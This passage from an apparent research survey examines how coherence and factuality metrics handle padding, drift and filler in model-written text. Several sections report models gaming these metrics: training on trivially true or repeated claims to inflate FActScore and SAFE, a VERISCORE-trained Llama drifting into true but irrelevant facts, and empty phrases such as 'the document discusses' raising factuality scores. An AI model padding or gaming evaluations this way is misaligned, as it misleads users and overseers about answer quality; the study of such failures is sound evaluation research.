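Sentences can also belong together without sharing an entity. *Joint Modeling of Entities and Discourse Relations for Coherence Assessment* (Liu and Strube, 2025) gives an example in which a citywide strike helps to explain why John couldn't get to the airport. The second sentence mentions the strike and the third describes an instance of it. The two share no entity, but a discourse relation, "instantiation", connects them. Discourse relations aren't enough on their own either. If the last sentence said that Maria couldn't get to the airport, the strike could still be the reason, but the reader would wonder what had happened to John.

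Liu and Strube therefore combined both kinds of evidence. One program found the nouns and worked out which expressions referred to the same thing, and another labelled the relation, if any, between each pair of neighbouring sentences. They then trained a neural network to predict, from this information and the text, whether people had rated the text's coherence low, medium or high. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the version built on Llama 3.1.

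| Information used | Emails, forum posts and reviews | Stories by GPT-3 | Essays by English learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 59.3 | 63.1 | 74.2 |
| Text and entities | 60.7 | 65.8 | 75.9 |
| Text and relations | 61.5 | 66.7 | 76.0 |
| Text, entities and relations | 63.2 | 69.1 | 77.8 |

The improvement is consistent but small, and the full model still misjudged more than a third of the everyday texts. It helped most with low-rated essays, which are the ones a tool for finding faults needs to identify. In one group of essays, over 90% of which had medium or high ratings, accuracy on the low-rated essays rose from 67% with text only to 81% with both kinds of evidence.

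The extra information in the full model did not make up for a change in the kind of text. When Liu and Strube trained the model only on emails from the energy company Enron, it got 54% right on the other emails, forum posts and reviews, compared with an average of 64% on those three groups in the main experiment.

Llama also explained its ratings of individual texts. One was a chatty email that jumped from a hoax to Enron's share price to a wedding, and people had rated its coherence low. When given the list of shared entities, Llama called one of them "a positive sign of coherence" and rated the email medium. When given the relations instead, it wrote that most of them merely joined one idea to the next, and it rated the email low, as people had. Llama's explanations may not reflect what caused its ratings, but the entity grid treats shared entities as a sign of coherence by design.

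In the bread answer, a good relation parser should find no relation between the mention of the tomb and the sentences around it. But it would miss most of the other padding, much as the entity graph does, because restatement counts as a relation and each step of the drift follows from the previous one.

### Similar and predictable text

Embeddings allow a simpler comparison that needs neither a parser nor a list of entities. If $\mathbf{z}_i$ is the embedding of sentence $i$ in a text of $n$ sentences, the average similarity of neighbours is

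$$\text{local similarity} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{z}_{i+1})$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a text has four sentences and its neighbouring pairs have cosines of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, for an average coherence score of 0.5. Copying one sentence and placing the copy directly after it makes the text worse, but it adds a pair with a cosine of 1 and so raises the score to 0.63.

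Gradual drift is just as hard to catch this way. If each embedding turns 30 degrees from the last, always in the same direction, every neighbouring pair has a similarity of 0.87. After three steps, the embedding is at right angles to the first, so their similarity is 0.

The result also depends on how the program represents the text. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much human and model writing changed over matched sequences of text. Human writing changed more in 68% to 80% of comparisons based on sentence embeddings or on cognitive and emotional features, but in only 22% to 26% of those based on word frequencies. The study was not about padding, but an evaluator who treated change as a fault would usually rate the human writing worse with the first two representations and the model writing worse with word frequencies.

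Some researchers use predictability as a stand-in for coherence. A language model gives each token $y_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(y_i \mid y_{<i})\right)$$

Low perplexity means that a model can easily predict the text, and repeating a recent sentence makes text easier to predict. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, had GPT-2 continue human-written passages by always choosing the most probable next token, a method known for producing repetitive loops. These continuations had a perplexity of 2.9, compared with 27.7 for the human-written text. Lower perplexity is usually treated as better, so by this measure GPT-2's continuations scored far better than the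 human text.

*Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garcés Arias, 2026) also found that predictability was a weak guide to quality. It tracked the average log probability of 250 model-written texts from beginning to end and measured how closely each curve resembled those of human texts. This resemblance had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's ratings of overall quality, while the same comparison using a measure of non-repetition had a correlation of 0.54. Because the ratings covered quality in general, they can't show how well predictability tracks coherence.

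*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes a more direct comparison by Ilinykh and colleagues, who scored 60 human stories about sequences of film images, and stories by five models, for coherence. The score combined five measures, including continuity of reference, changes of topic and the variety of discourse relations. The human stories averaged 0.50 and the models' between 0.32 and 0.45. The human stories were also less predictable, with a perplexity of 13.6 according to one model, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories. A greater variety of discourse relations may not make a story more coherent. But if the combined score is even roughly right, choosing the more predictable story would usually mean choosing the less coherent one.

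### Shuffled sentences and intruders

Researchers have mostly tested coherence models by shuffling the sentences of a published article and checking whether the model scores the original higher than the shuffled version. Guessing would be right half the time. Liu and Strube cite a model from 2021 that was right 97.88% of the time. In another version of the test, a sentence is removed and the model has to find its original position.

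A high score on shuffled text is weak evidence that a model can detect other kinds of incoherence. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, retrained an earlier model that reached 94% on shuffled news articles. It scored only 56% at telling an intact Wikipedia passage from a copy containing one foreign sentence. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* also found the reverse pattern, with a model that ignored sentence order doing relatively well at rating everyday texts. A shuffled article contains no sentence that doesn't belong in it, so the shuffle test can't measure whether a model finds padding.

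The intruder-sentence task of Shen and colleagues comes closer. They took about 106,000 opening sections from Wikipedia and 73,000 beginnings of CNN news stories, each three to eight sentences long. In roughly half, they replaced one sentence with one from the ten most similar documents. They never replaced the opening sentence, because readers need it to identify the subject. They also rejected intruders that were too similar to the original sentence, since spotting those would often require outside knowledge. Among the remaining candidates, they favoured intruders that an existing model failed to detect.

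A program then had to decide whether each document contained an intruder, and which sentence it was. Shen and colleagues scored the first decision by accuracy and the second by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table gives results for the best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, and for people.

| Who or what looked for the intruder | Tested on | Accuracy by document (%) | F1 by sentence (%) |
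|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Wikipedia | Wikipedia | 81.7 | 71.5 |
| Model trained on CNN | Wikipedia | 66.6 | 33.2 |
| Model trained on CNN | CNN | 96.9 | 95.9 |
| Model trained on Wikipedia | CNN | 89.1 | 86.7 |
| Paid online workers | Wikipedia | 66.6 | 35.9 |
| One of the researchers | 100 CNN documents | 74.0 | 57.8 |

On the Wikipedia documents, people did only modestly better than the 57.3% accuracy they would have got by always answering "no intruder". The model seems much better than people, but only on material similar to its training data. The model trained on CNN documents and tested on Wikipedia had an F1 less than half that of the model trained on Wikipedia, and slightly below the human score.

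Even ALBERT's best result on Wikipedia overstates how well it judged coherence. Shen and colleagues looked at documents on which all five workers had agreed, and found 181 altered ones that the model got right and the workers got wrong. In 97% of these, finding the intruder sentence required checking facts, which the workers had been told not to do. ALBERT was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it may have detected that a sentence was false or unfamiliar without detecting any break in the text. When the intruder sentence obviously broke the flow or logic, several of the models were at least 87% accurate.

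Jwalapuram and colleagues then trained a model to generalise better. They trained it only on *Wall Street Journal* articles, comparing each original with the five shuffled copies that the model was worst at distinguishing from coherent text. The model ranked the original above the altered version in 98.6% of shuffled pairs, 93.4% of CNN intruder pairs and 72.0% of Wikipedia intruder pairs. This was a large improvement on earlier models, which did little better than chance on Wikipedia. But these percentages aren't comparable with Shen and colleagues' accuracy, because the model always had the intact version to compare, which someone checking a new report wouldn't have.

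### Damage compared with paraphrase

To find faults in a text, a metric must respond more to damage than to harmless rewriting. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested whether CHORD, which they designed to measure the difference between generated and human text, does this.

CHORD puts each passage into a prompt that ends "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas, means in one word:". The language model, normally Qwen3.5-27B, never gives its answer. Instead, the program reads the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, a list of 5,120 numbers from which the model would go on to compute the next word. If two hidden states are a distance $d$ apart, their similarity is

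$$k = e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If $G$ is the collection of generated passages, $H$ the human collection and $\bar{k}$ an average similarity, then

$$\text{CHORD} = \bar{k}(G,G) + \bar{k}(H,H) - 2\,\bar{k}(G,H)$$

For example, if passages have an average similarity of 0.6 both within and between the collections, the score is zero. If the similarity between the collections drops to 0.5, the score rises to 0.2.

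For the test, the researchers damaged 500 passages in nine ways. Another language model introduced contradictions, reversed causes and effects, broke transitions and inserted off-topic phrases. In one passage that praised "the virtues of physical education", it replaced that phrase with "the virtues of chess strategy". Simple programs shuffled or repeated sentences and words, or added sentences from elsewhere. As a control, the language model paraphrased the same passages without changing their meaning.

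The researchers compared CHORD with perplexity and with MAUVE, an older measure that sorts two collections of text into clusters and compares how each collection is distributed across the clusters. They also asked the same Qwen model to rate each passage's coherence from 0 to 10. The table shows how far each score moved under the heaviest damage, in units of its normal variation between samples of human text.

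| Change to the passages | Perplexity | MAUVE with GPT-2 | CHORD | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 0.3 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 27.6 | 84.3 | 16.2 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 9.5 |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 21.0 | 331 | 26.0 |
| Off-topic sentences | 1.8 | 18.9 | 79.7 | 16.9 |
| Shuffled sentences | 7.4 | 24.5 | 358 | 28.1 |
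| Repeated sentences | 62.4 | 56.5 | 857 | 42.6 |
| Sentences from other documents | 35.9 | 44.9 | 1,082 | 53.0 |

Perplexity hardly changed in response to contradictions, reversed causes, broken transitions or off-topic sentences. MAUVE changed a lot, but about as much for a paraphrase as for a contradiction, so a high score could mean that a text contradicts itself or just uses different words. CHORD reliably responded more to each of the nine kinds of damage than to paraphrase. When only one sentence in each passage was altered, it still detected contradictions and off-topic sentences but not reversed causes.

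Most of the advantage came from the choice of language model. Qwen's hidden states also detected all nine kinds of damage when combined with MAUVE's way of comparing collections, whereas GPT-2's hidden states detected three when combined with CHORD's formula. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the table partly compares an old model with a new one. The newer embedding models tested did better than the older measures on broken transitions and off-topic sentences, but none of them detected reversed causes.

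The researchers also checked whether CHORD was just responding to the style of the editing model, another Qwen model. When a Mistral model made the edits instead, CHORD detected 11 of the 12 combinations of fault and severity that relied on a language model, compared with 10 for the Qwen edits.

CHORD's ranking of eight versions of GPT-2, which differed in size and in how they chose words, had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ranking of which text made the most sense. With only eight items, this means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. On the same test, perplexity scored 0.88, two other measures scored 0.93, and MAUVE with GPT-2 scored −0.19. These results give good reason to distrust that version of MAUVE, but little reason to prefer CHORD over the others. All eight GPT-2 versions were also far weaker than current models, whose faults may be subtler.

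CHORD clearly penalised sentences repeated word for word, unlike the entity grid or neighbour similarity. But the nine kinds of damage omit other important forms of padding, namely restatements in new words, truisms and accurate detail that nobody needed. The damage labelled topic drift is an abrupt insertion, like the tomb in the bread answer, so it doesn't test whether CHORD would detect a gradual slide from refrigerators to power cuts.

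### Finding the fault in one document

CHORD compares collections, so a developer might learn from a poor score that a new model's reports are less coherent than human ones, but not which reports or paragraphs are bad. The formula would produce a number for a single document, but that number would also depend on the document's subject and style, because hidden states contain information about more than coherence. The researchers also cut every passage to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, so they did not test whether CHORD works on a 3,000-word report.

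One test of CHORD planted an off-topic sentence at the beginning, middle or end of a passage to see whether the position of a fault matters. Without the coherence prompt, the last hidden state responded 16.4 times as strongly to a sentence at the end as to one at the beginning. With the prompt, the ratio fell to 1.7. CHORD can therefore detect an early digression, but its score doesn't show where the digression is. An evaluator could delete each paragraph in turn and see whether the score improves, but this method would need testing first, since deleting a useful paragraph also changes the score.

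Direct ratings suit a single document better, because the judge scores each passage separately. In the researchers' test, the average rating also distinguished all nine kinds of damage from paraphrase and barely changed in response to paraphrase. CHORD's much larger numbers mean that its score changed more relative to its own random variation, which helps when comparing collections but doesn't make it better at finding a bad paragraph.

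### Drift from what?

Some measures of drift compare a document's end with its beginning. Naparstek (2026), in *Projected Autoregression*, takes the set of content words in the first third, $A$, and the set in the last third, $B$, and calculates

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. Leaving out very common words such as "is" and "many", the first third of the bread answer has 16 distinct words and the last third has 17. Only "bread" is in both, so drift is $1 - 1/32$, or 0.97. This high score seems right because the answer does drift. But if the last third were a copy of the first, the answer would get 0, the best possible score.

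Naparstek measured drift in text from seven combinations of model and method, using 50 prompts. Six scored between 0.88 and 0.97. The seventh, which always chose the most probable next token, scored 0.45. Naparstek attributes this apparently good result to repetition.

The formula also penalises documents for making progress. A good report on stale bread might begin with the chemistry of starch and end with advice on where to keep a loaf, and these parts would naturally use different words. A better test is whether each section serves the question and does what the outline planned for it. If $\mathbf{q}$ is the embedding of the question, $\mathbf{p}_i$ that of the outline's description of section $i$, and $\mathbf{z}_i$ that of the section's text, then two kinds of drift are

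$$\text{drift of the plan}_i = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{p}_i, \mathbf{q}) \qquad\qquad \text{drift of the text}_i = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{z}_i, \mathbf{p}_i)$$

The table applies this to an invented report whose last section should discuss freezing bread but turns to power cuts. The similarity values are also invented, and low values mean drift.

| Planned section | Text and previous section | Text and opening section | Plan and question | Text and plan |
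|---|---|---|---|---|
| How starch hardens | – | – | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Why cold speeds it up | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Where to keep a loaf | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Whether to freeze bread | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Comparing neighbouring sections reveals no problem. Comparing each section with the opening flags the useful advice about storage almost as strongly as the digression. Only comparing each section with the plan singles out the last section. The plan still needs to be compared with the question, because a model that writes its own outline can plan an irrelevant section and then follow the plan.

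Real embeddings may not separate the sections so neatly. Necessary background, for example, can look remote from the question. An evaluator would therefore need to set thresholds using documents with known faults, and read the flagged sections before cutting anything.

A section that repeated the answer in new words would get full marks on even a reliable measure of drift, because it would match both the question and the plan. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) deals with a similar problem in sentences written to fill gaps in stories. Its rubric has one score from 1 to 5 for how well each sentence connects with the text on both sides and another for informativeness. A sentence that copies its context gets 1 for informativeness, however smoothly it connects. On this rubric, "In a cold fridge, in other words, the starch hardens sooner" could score high for connection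 but would lose marks for informativeness because the reader already knows what it says.

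## Can fact and entailment checks tell substance from filler?

Fact checks compare a text's statements with outside evidence, so they can detect invented details that coherence metrics miss because the details fit the surrounding text. But most filler is true, so if an evaluator scores a text by the share or number of true statements, a writer can raise the score by adding safe, unnecessary sentences.

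### From a text to a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies of real people and checked them against Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore divided each biography into claims and measured factual precision. Later methods work in much the same way, in up to five steps:

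1. A language model splits the text into claims. Some methods keep only verifiable claims, which *VeriFastScore* (2025) defines as descriptions of a single event or state that a reliable outside source could confirm. The empty opening of the bread answer would probably not qualify.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. Nobody can check "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" without knowing which film.
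3. A program looks for evidence. FActScore uses the Wikipedia page about the person, while SAFE, a method from 2024, runs five Google searches per claim by default.
4. A model judges whether the evidence entails the claim.
5. The program combines the verdicts into a score.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared FActScore, SAFE and its own method, BAFE, with the verdicts of three people on 786 claims from biographies. BAFE searches Google only when Wikipedia doesn't support a claim.

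| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did worst mainly because a single Wikipedia page leaves out so much. The choice of evidence can matter more than the choice of model. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured a precision of 0.35 when they checked biographies by Llama 3.1 with web search, but 0.14 when they checked the same biographies against the person's Wikipedia article. Many "unsupported" claims were therefore just missing from Wikipedia.

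The original, human version of FActScore penalised some padding. Annotators labelled 8% to 15% of claims "irrelevant", depending on the model, instead of supported or unsupported. The published score is the share of all claims that were supported, so an irrelevant claim lowered it as much as a false one. With InstructGPT and ChatGPT, most of these claims were irrelevant because they built on an earlier error. PerplexityAI more often copied search results that had little to do with the person described. The automatic version lacks this penalty because it only classifies each claim as true or false.

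### How true filler raises the score

A text with one true claim and nothing else has perfect precision. To avoid rewarding such texts, SAFE combines precision with a form of recall. If a text makes $T$ claims, of which the evidence supports $S$, then

$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. The formula doesn't specify which claims, so any supported claim counts. The table uses $K = 20$ and shows what happens when a writer adds filler to a text with 6 supported claims out of 10.

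| Version | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| With 10 trivially true claims | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With 10 paraphrases of one true claim | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With 90 trivially true claims | 96 | 100 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Any of these, after removing the filler | 6 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

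Adding ten useless sentences doubles the score, even though the four false claims are still there. The same formula gives the padded answer about bread an F1@20 of 0.52 because all seven of its claims are true. The two sentences that answer the question score only 0.18 by themselves.

The value of $K$ can make this worse. *VERISCORE* (2024), a widely used successor to SAFE, sets it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being tested. If most of those models pad their answers, the median rises and a concise answer loses recall. Amatya and colleagues scored the same Llama biographies using the medians of different groups of models. The score was 0.44 when $K$ was 5 and 0.33 when $K$ was 29.

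Researchers still rely on this formula. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VERISCORE as its main measure and describes the recall term as helpfulness. Under that definition, adding the sentence about the Roman baker's tomb makes the bread answer more helpful.

### Filtering out repeated and obvious claims

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter between splitting the text into claims and checking them. The filter removes repetition by testing whether one claim entails another, and removes obvious claims by comparing each with a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the same category. For biographies, the list might include "this person exists", "this person breathes" and "this person is famous".

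If $x_i$ is 1 when the filter keeps claim $i$ and 0 otherwise, it chooses the set that solves

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}$$

A further constraint requires most of the kept claims to follow from the sentences they came from, since the splitting step sometimes introduces errors. The weight $w_i$ measures how surprising a claim $c_i$ would be to someone who knew only one of the obvious statements $h$:

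$$w_i = \min_h \left[-\log p(c_i \mid h)\right]$$

A claim that is 99% likely given an obvious statement has a weight of 0.01, and one that is 5% likely has a weight of 3. The weights also stop a model from gaining credit by listing alternatives. If a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, the text might yield three claims: heads, tails, and both. The filter keeps only the combined claim, because it is the least likely, so the text scores 0 instead of getting credit for one correct guess.

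To test the filter, Jiang and colleagues trained models to inflate their scores with filler. They wrote example texts about five people, some full of obvious facts and others repetitive, and prompted Mistral 7B to write many more in each style. They then trained Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on these texts and had both write about other people. The table gives factual precision in per cent.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
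|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-2 can state few correct facts about most people, but its texts made up only of obvious statements scored higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies. The CORE filter cut their score almost to zero. GPT-2's repetitive texts scored badly even without the filter, probably because a model must produce at least one correct fact before repeating it can raise the score.

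In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added sentences from the cheating models. With enough filler, the altered biographies got higher FActScores than the unaltered ones, but this never happened with CORE.

The filter hardly changed the scores of ordinary biographies under SAFE, but it lowered those of ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. Some of the medical claims it removed may have been true and useful, since general statements that are obvious to a doctor can matter to a patient.

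A larger gap is that a claim can be new and surprising but irrelevant. In the bread answer, CORE should remove the claim that stale bread is less fresh and one of the two comparisons between fridge and kitchen. It would keep the claims about the tomb, the freezer and the power cut. The five remaining claims would give an F1@20 of 0.40, still more than twice the concise answer's score. Jiang and colleagues describe an optional version that multiplies each claim's weight by a yes-or-no judgement of relevance, which would help only when that judgement is correct.

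### Phrases with no content at all

Some metrics score a whole summary against its source without splitting it into claims, so a claim filter can't protect them. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. One result was the fragment "the document discusses". They also tried a sentence stating that the summary agrees with the document.

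Replacing an entire summary with one of these phrases raised the average score by more than 0.2 on four of the six metrics. These were SummaC-Conv, which uses entailment, and three models trained to check facts (UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck). Adding a phrase to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one case the researchers picked out, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 after they added "The document discusses."

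These phrases are unlike the text the metrics were developed for, so the effect may be smaller in normal use. But a model trained to score well on these metrics would be rewarded for producing such phrases. They barely affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to judge consistency directly. However, GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

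### True but off the subject

Training a model on a factuality score gives it an incentive to change the subject. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this when they trained Llama 3.1 8B with rewards based on VERISCORE. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details about him were available, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

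They compared several rewards, using GPT-4o to estimate how often people would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The table averages the results over six sets of questions.

| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
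| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with more weight on the number of claims | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and the number of claims produced the highest precision in the table but the least popular answers, so anyone who looked only at the factuality results would have chosen the worst of these models. Adding a relevance reward, given when a judge preferred the model's answer to the original model's, largely restored the answers' popularity, though precision was 1.6 points lower than with training on precision alone.

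Amatya and colleagues repeated this work on a smaller scale and found answers like the one about Leon Wildes. Asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, their model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider soil and climate. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 for factuality and 0 for relevance. It came from a run without the relevance reward, but a second run with that reward produced similar scores. The similar scores don't contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because Amatya and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as many steps and adjusted a small share of the model's parameters.

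Off-topic claims were also common without this kind of training. Amatya and colleagues call supported claims that are irrelevant to the prompt "filler claims." The original Llama model and the four trained versions that wrote at length each included at least one in 36% to 46% of their biographies. When the researchers stopped giving credit for irrelevant claims, the original model's precision fell from 0.35 to 0.28 on biographies and from 0.62 to 0.49 on a broader set of questions.

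Researchers disagree about whether to include a relevance check. SAFE has one, but VERISCORE leaves it out because it removed too many claims that were worth verifying. Zhao and colleagues also omitted it because they had seen no completely irrelevant statements in current models' answers. An audit by Amatya and colleagues gives both sides some support. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed, the language model that judged relevance was right about 99% of the claims it kept, but only 55% of those it removed. Filler evidently exists, but a filter like this one would delete almost as much relevant material as irrelevant. The falls in precision above are therefore upper limits.

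### Giving important claims more weight

Counting every claim equally also hides the failure that matters most to a reader, which is a response that omits the answer to the question or gets it wrong while everything else in it is correct. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this with 6,733 questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question in a paragraph, then make two altered copies, one without the most important information and one with that information wrong. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, one copy omits the sentence that names the Apache and the other begins by naming the Sioux.

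The researchers' VITAL metrics use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, whether or not it is true, and score only the vital claims. They measure recall against the vital nuggets in a list drawn from reference documents. The table gives percentages for questions with a single correct answer.

| Measure | Unaltered answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
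|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, all claims | 82.6 | 82.8 | 76.6 |
| Precision, vital claims | 72.8 | 72.2 | 48.7 |
| Recall, all nuggets | 27.7 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Recall, vital nuggets | 52.4 | 27.5 | 36.7 |
| Answers with any unsupported vital claim | 45.0 | 42.2 | 89.5 |
| Answers lacking any vital nugget | 54.3 | 68.1 | 68.5 |

FActScore did not fall when the key fact was missing, and fell by only six points when it was wrong. The unaltered answers had an average of 22 claims, so one error lowers the score by less than five points. Only about four of the 22 were vital, while ten were less important. These figures show how much of an ordinary FActScore comes from background, but not that GPT-4o tends to pad, since the prompts had asked for a paragraph.

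Restricting the score to vital claims made wrong answers much easier to detect, but the yes-or-no versions are too sensitive to use alone, since they flagged an unsupported vital claim in 45% of unaltered answers. Some of these flags may reflect real errors in GPT-4o's original answers, and others may be mistakes by the checker. The improvement nearly disappeared on open requests such as "tell me about George Washington", because no single fact is the answer. On these requests, a wrong key fact lowered FActScore by 4.8 points and vital precision by 7.3.

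VITAL doesn't penalise filler either. If the labels are right, adding ten true but unimportant claims to an answer leaves its vital precision and recall unchanged. That is better than doubling the score, but a bloated answer still scores the same as a concise one with the same vital claims.

More recent work focuses on recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces the fixed number $K$ with a set of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question, and measures how well an answer covers the important ones. A fact about Roman tombs would then add nothing to recall, though it could still raise precision. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) argues that weighting facts by importance isn't enough, because a flat list of true-or-false checks can't represent how an answer orders and groups its facts. This limitation also applies to padding, since a list of claims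 looks the same whether the answer comes in the first sentence or after 20 sentences of background.

### Precision falls as answers lengthen

Factual precision would help detect padding if padding consisted of guesses instead of truisms. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people in about 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

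They tested three possible causes, all on biographies. One was that early errors lead to later ones. An unsupported claim did make the next claim slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but the effect did not extend beyond that claim. They also put an error into the first sentence and had GPT-4o write the rest. Precision fell by only half a percentage point in the second sentence and rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, across all the text after the first sentence.

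Another possible cause was that the model loses accuracy as the preceding text gets longer. The researchers had GPT-4o write a section on a person's early life, varying its length, and then a 200-word section on their career. Precision in the career section was 92.5% when the early-life section was about 100 words long and 92.3% when it was about 400.

The remaining hypothesis was that the model uses its most reliable knowledge first and then turns to less reliable details, which Zhao and colleagues call "facts exhaustion". They compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics, keeping total length the same. For early life and career, precision was 86.0% when each topic had its own 400-word text and 88.3% when the two shared one. The other two pairs showed similar gains, of up to 2.9 points. They conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause.

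This fits the evidence better than the alternatives, although the checking could account for part of the fall. Later details tend to be more obscure, and a search is less likely to find evidence for an obscure fact, even a true one. Amatya and colleagues found that VERISCORE was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. BAFE may do better, but its 89% agreement with people leaves room for an error of a few points. The experiment also used only GPT-4o, and a model that can look things up might run out of facts much later.

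Falling precision is a poor signal of padding, because a model that has run out of facts can either guess, which lowers precision, or write truisms, which raises it. The fall in precision is also too small to stop F1@K from favouring length. Suppose the 100-word biography makes 12 claims and the 500-word one makes 60. With $K$ at 20 and the precisions Zhao and colleagues measured, the short biography scores 0.71 and the long one 0.95.

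### Testing the document against itself

Entailment can also find redundancy without any outside evidence. Instead of asking whether a source entails a claim, the evaluator asks whether the earlier part of the same document does. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the claims in order,

$$\text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{number of claims } c_i \text{ that some earlier } c_j \text{ entails}}{n}$$

In the bread answer, the test should flag the restatement about the cold fridge and the truism about stale bread, for a score of 2/7. Unlike the compression ratio, it doesn't depend on shared wording, so it can detect a paraphrase.

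An editor deciding what to cut should test only whether earlier text entails later text, not the reverse. Suppose a response says "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge" and later says "Bread goes stale three times as fast in the fridge". The second claim entails the first, but it isn't redundant because it adds a number. CORE, by contrast, treats the two as a conflicting pair and keeps whichever is more informative, which works for counting claims.

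A claim can follow from earlier claims without repeating them. For example, a reader who knows the premises of a proof may never have drawn its conclusion. Comparing claims one pair at a time mostly avoids mistaking such conclusions for repetition, since a conclusion usually needs several premises together.

Entailment mistakes are a bigger problem in long documents, which have many more pairs of claims to test. In one set of answers, Amatya and colleagues counted up to 10 claims per 100 words. At that rate, a 3,000-word report has 300 claims and 44,850 pairs. If the entailment model wrongly reports a match in 1% of them, it will produce about 450 false matches, more than one per claim. The evaluator could first use embeddings to select pairs with similar meanings, then test only those for entailment. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping one entailment model for another hardly changed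 CORE's scores, with correlations of 0.98 or more, but they tested this on short biographies.

### Support is not usefulness

An entailment check can show that the document or an outside source supports a claim, but not that a reader needs it. Vague claims also pass more easily. If a source supports "the tomb of the baker Eurysaces stands in Rome", it also supports "a tomb stands in Rome" and "Rome has old buildings". Each successive claim is less informative and harder to get wrong, so a model can improve its support score by being less specific.

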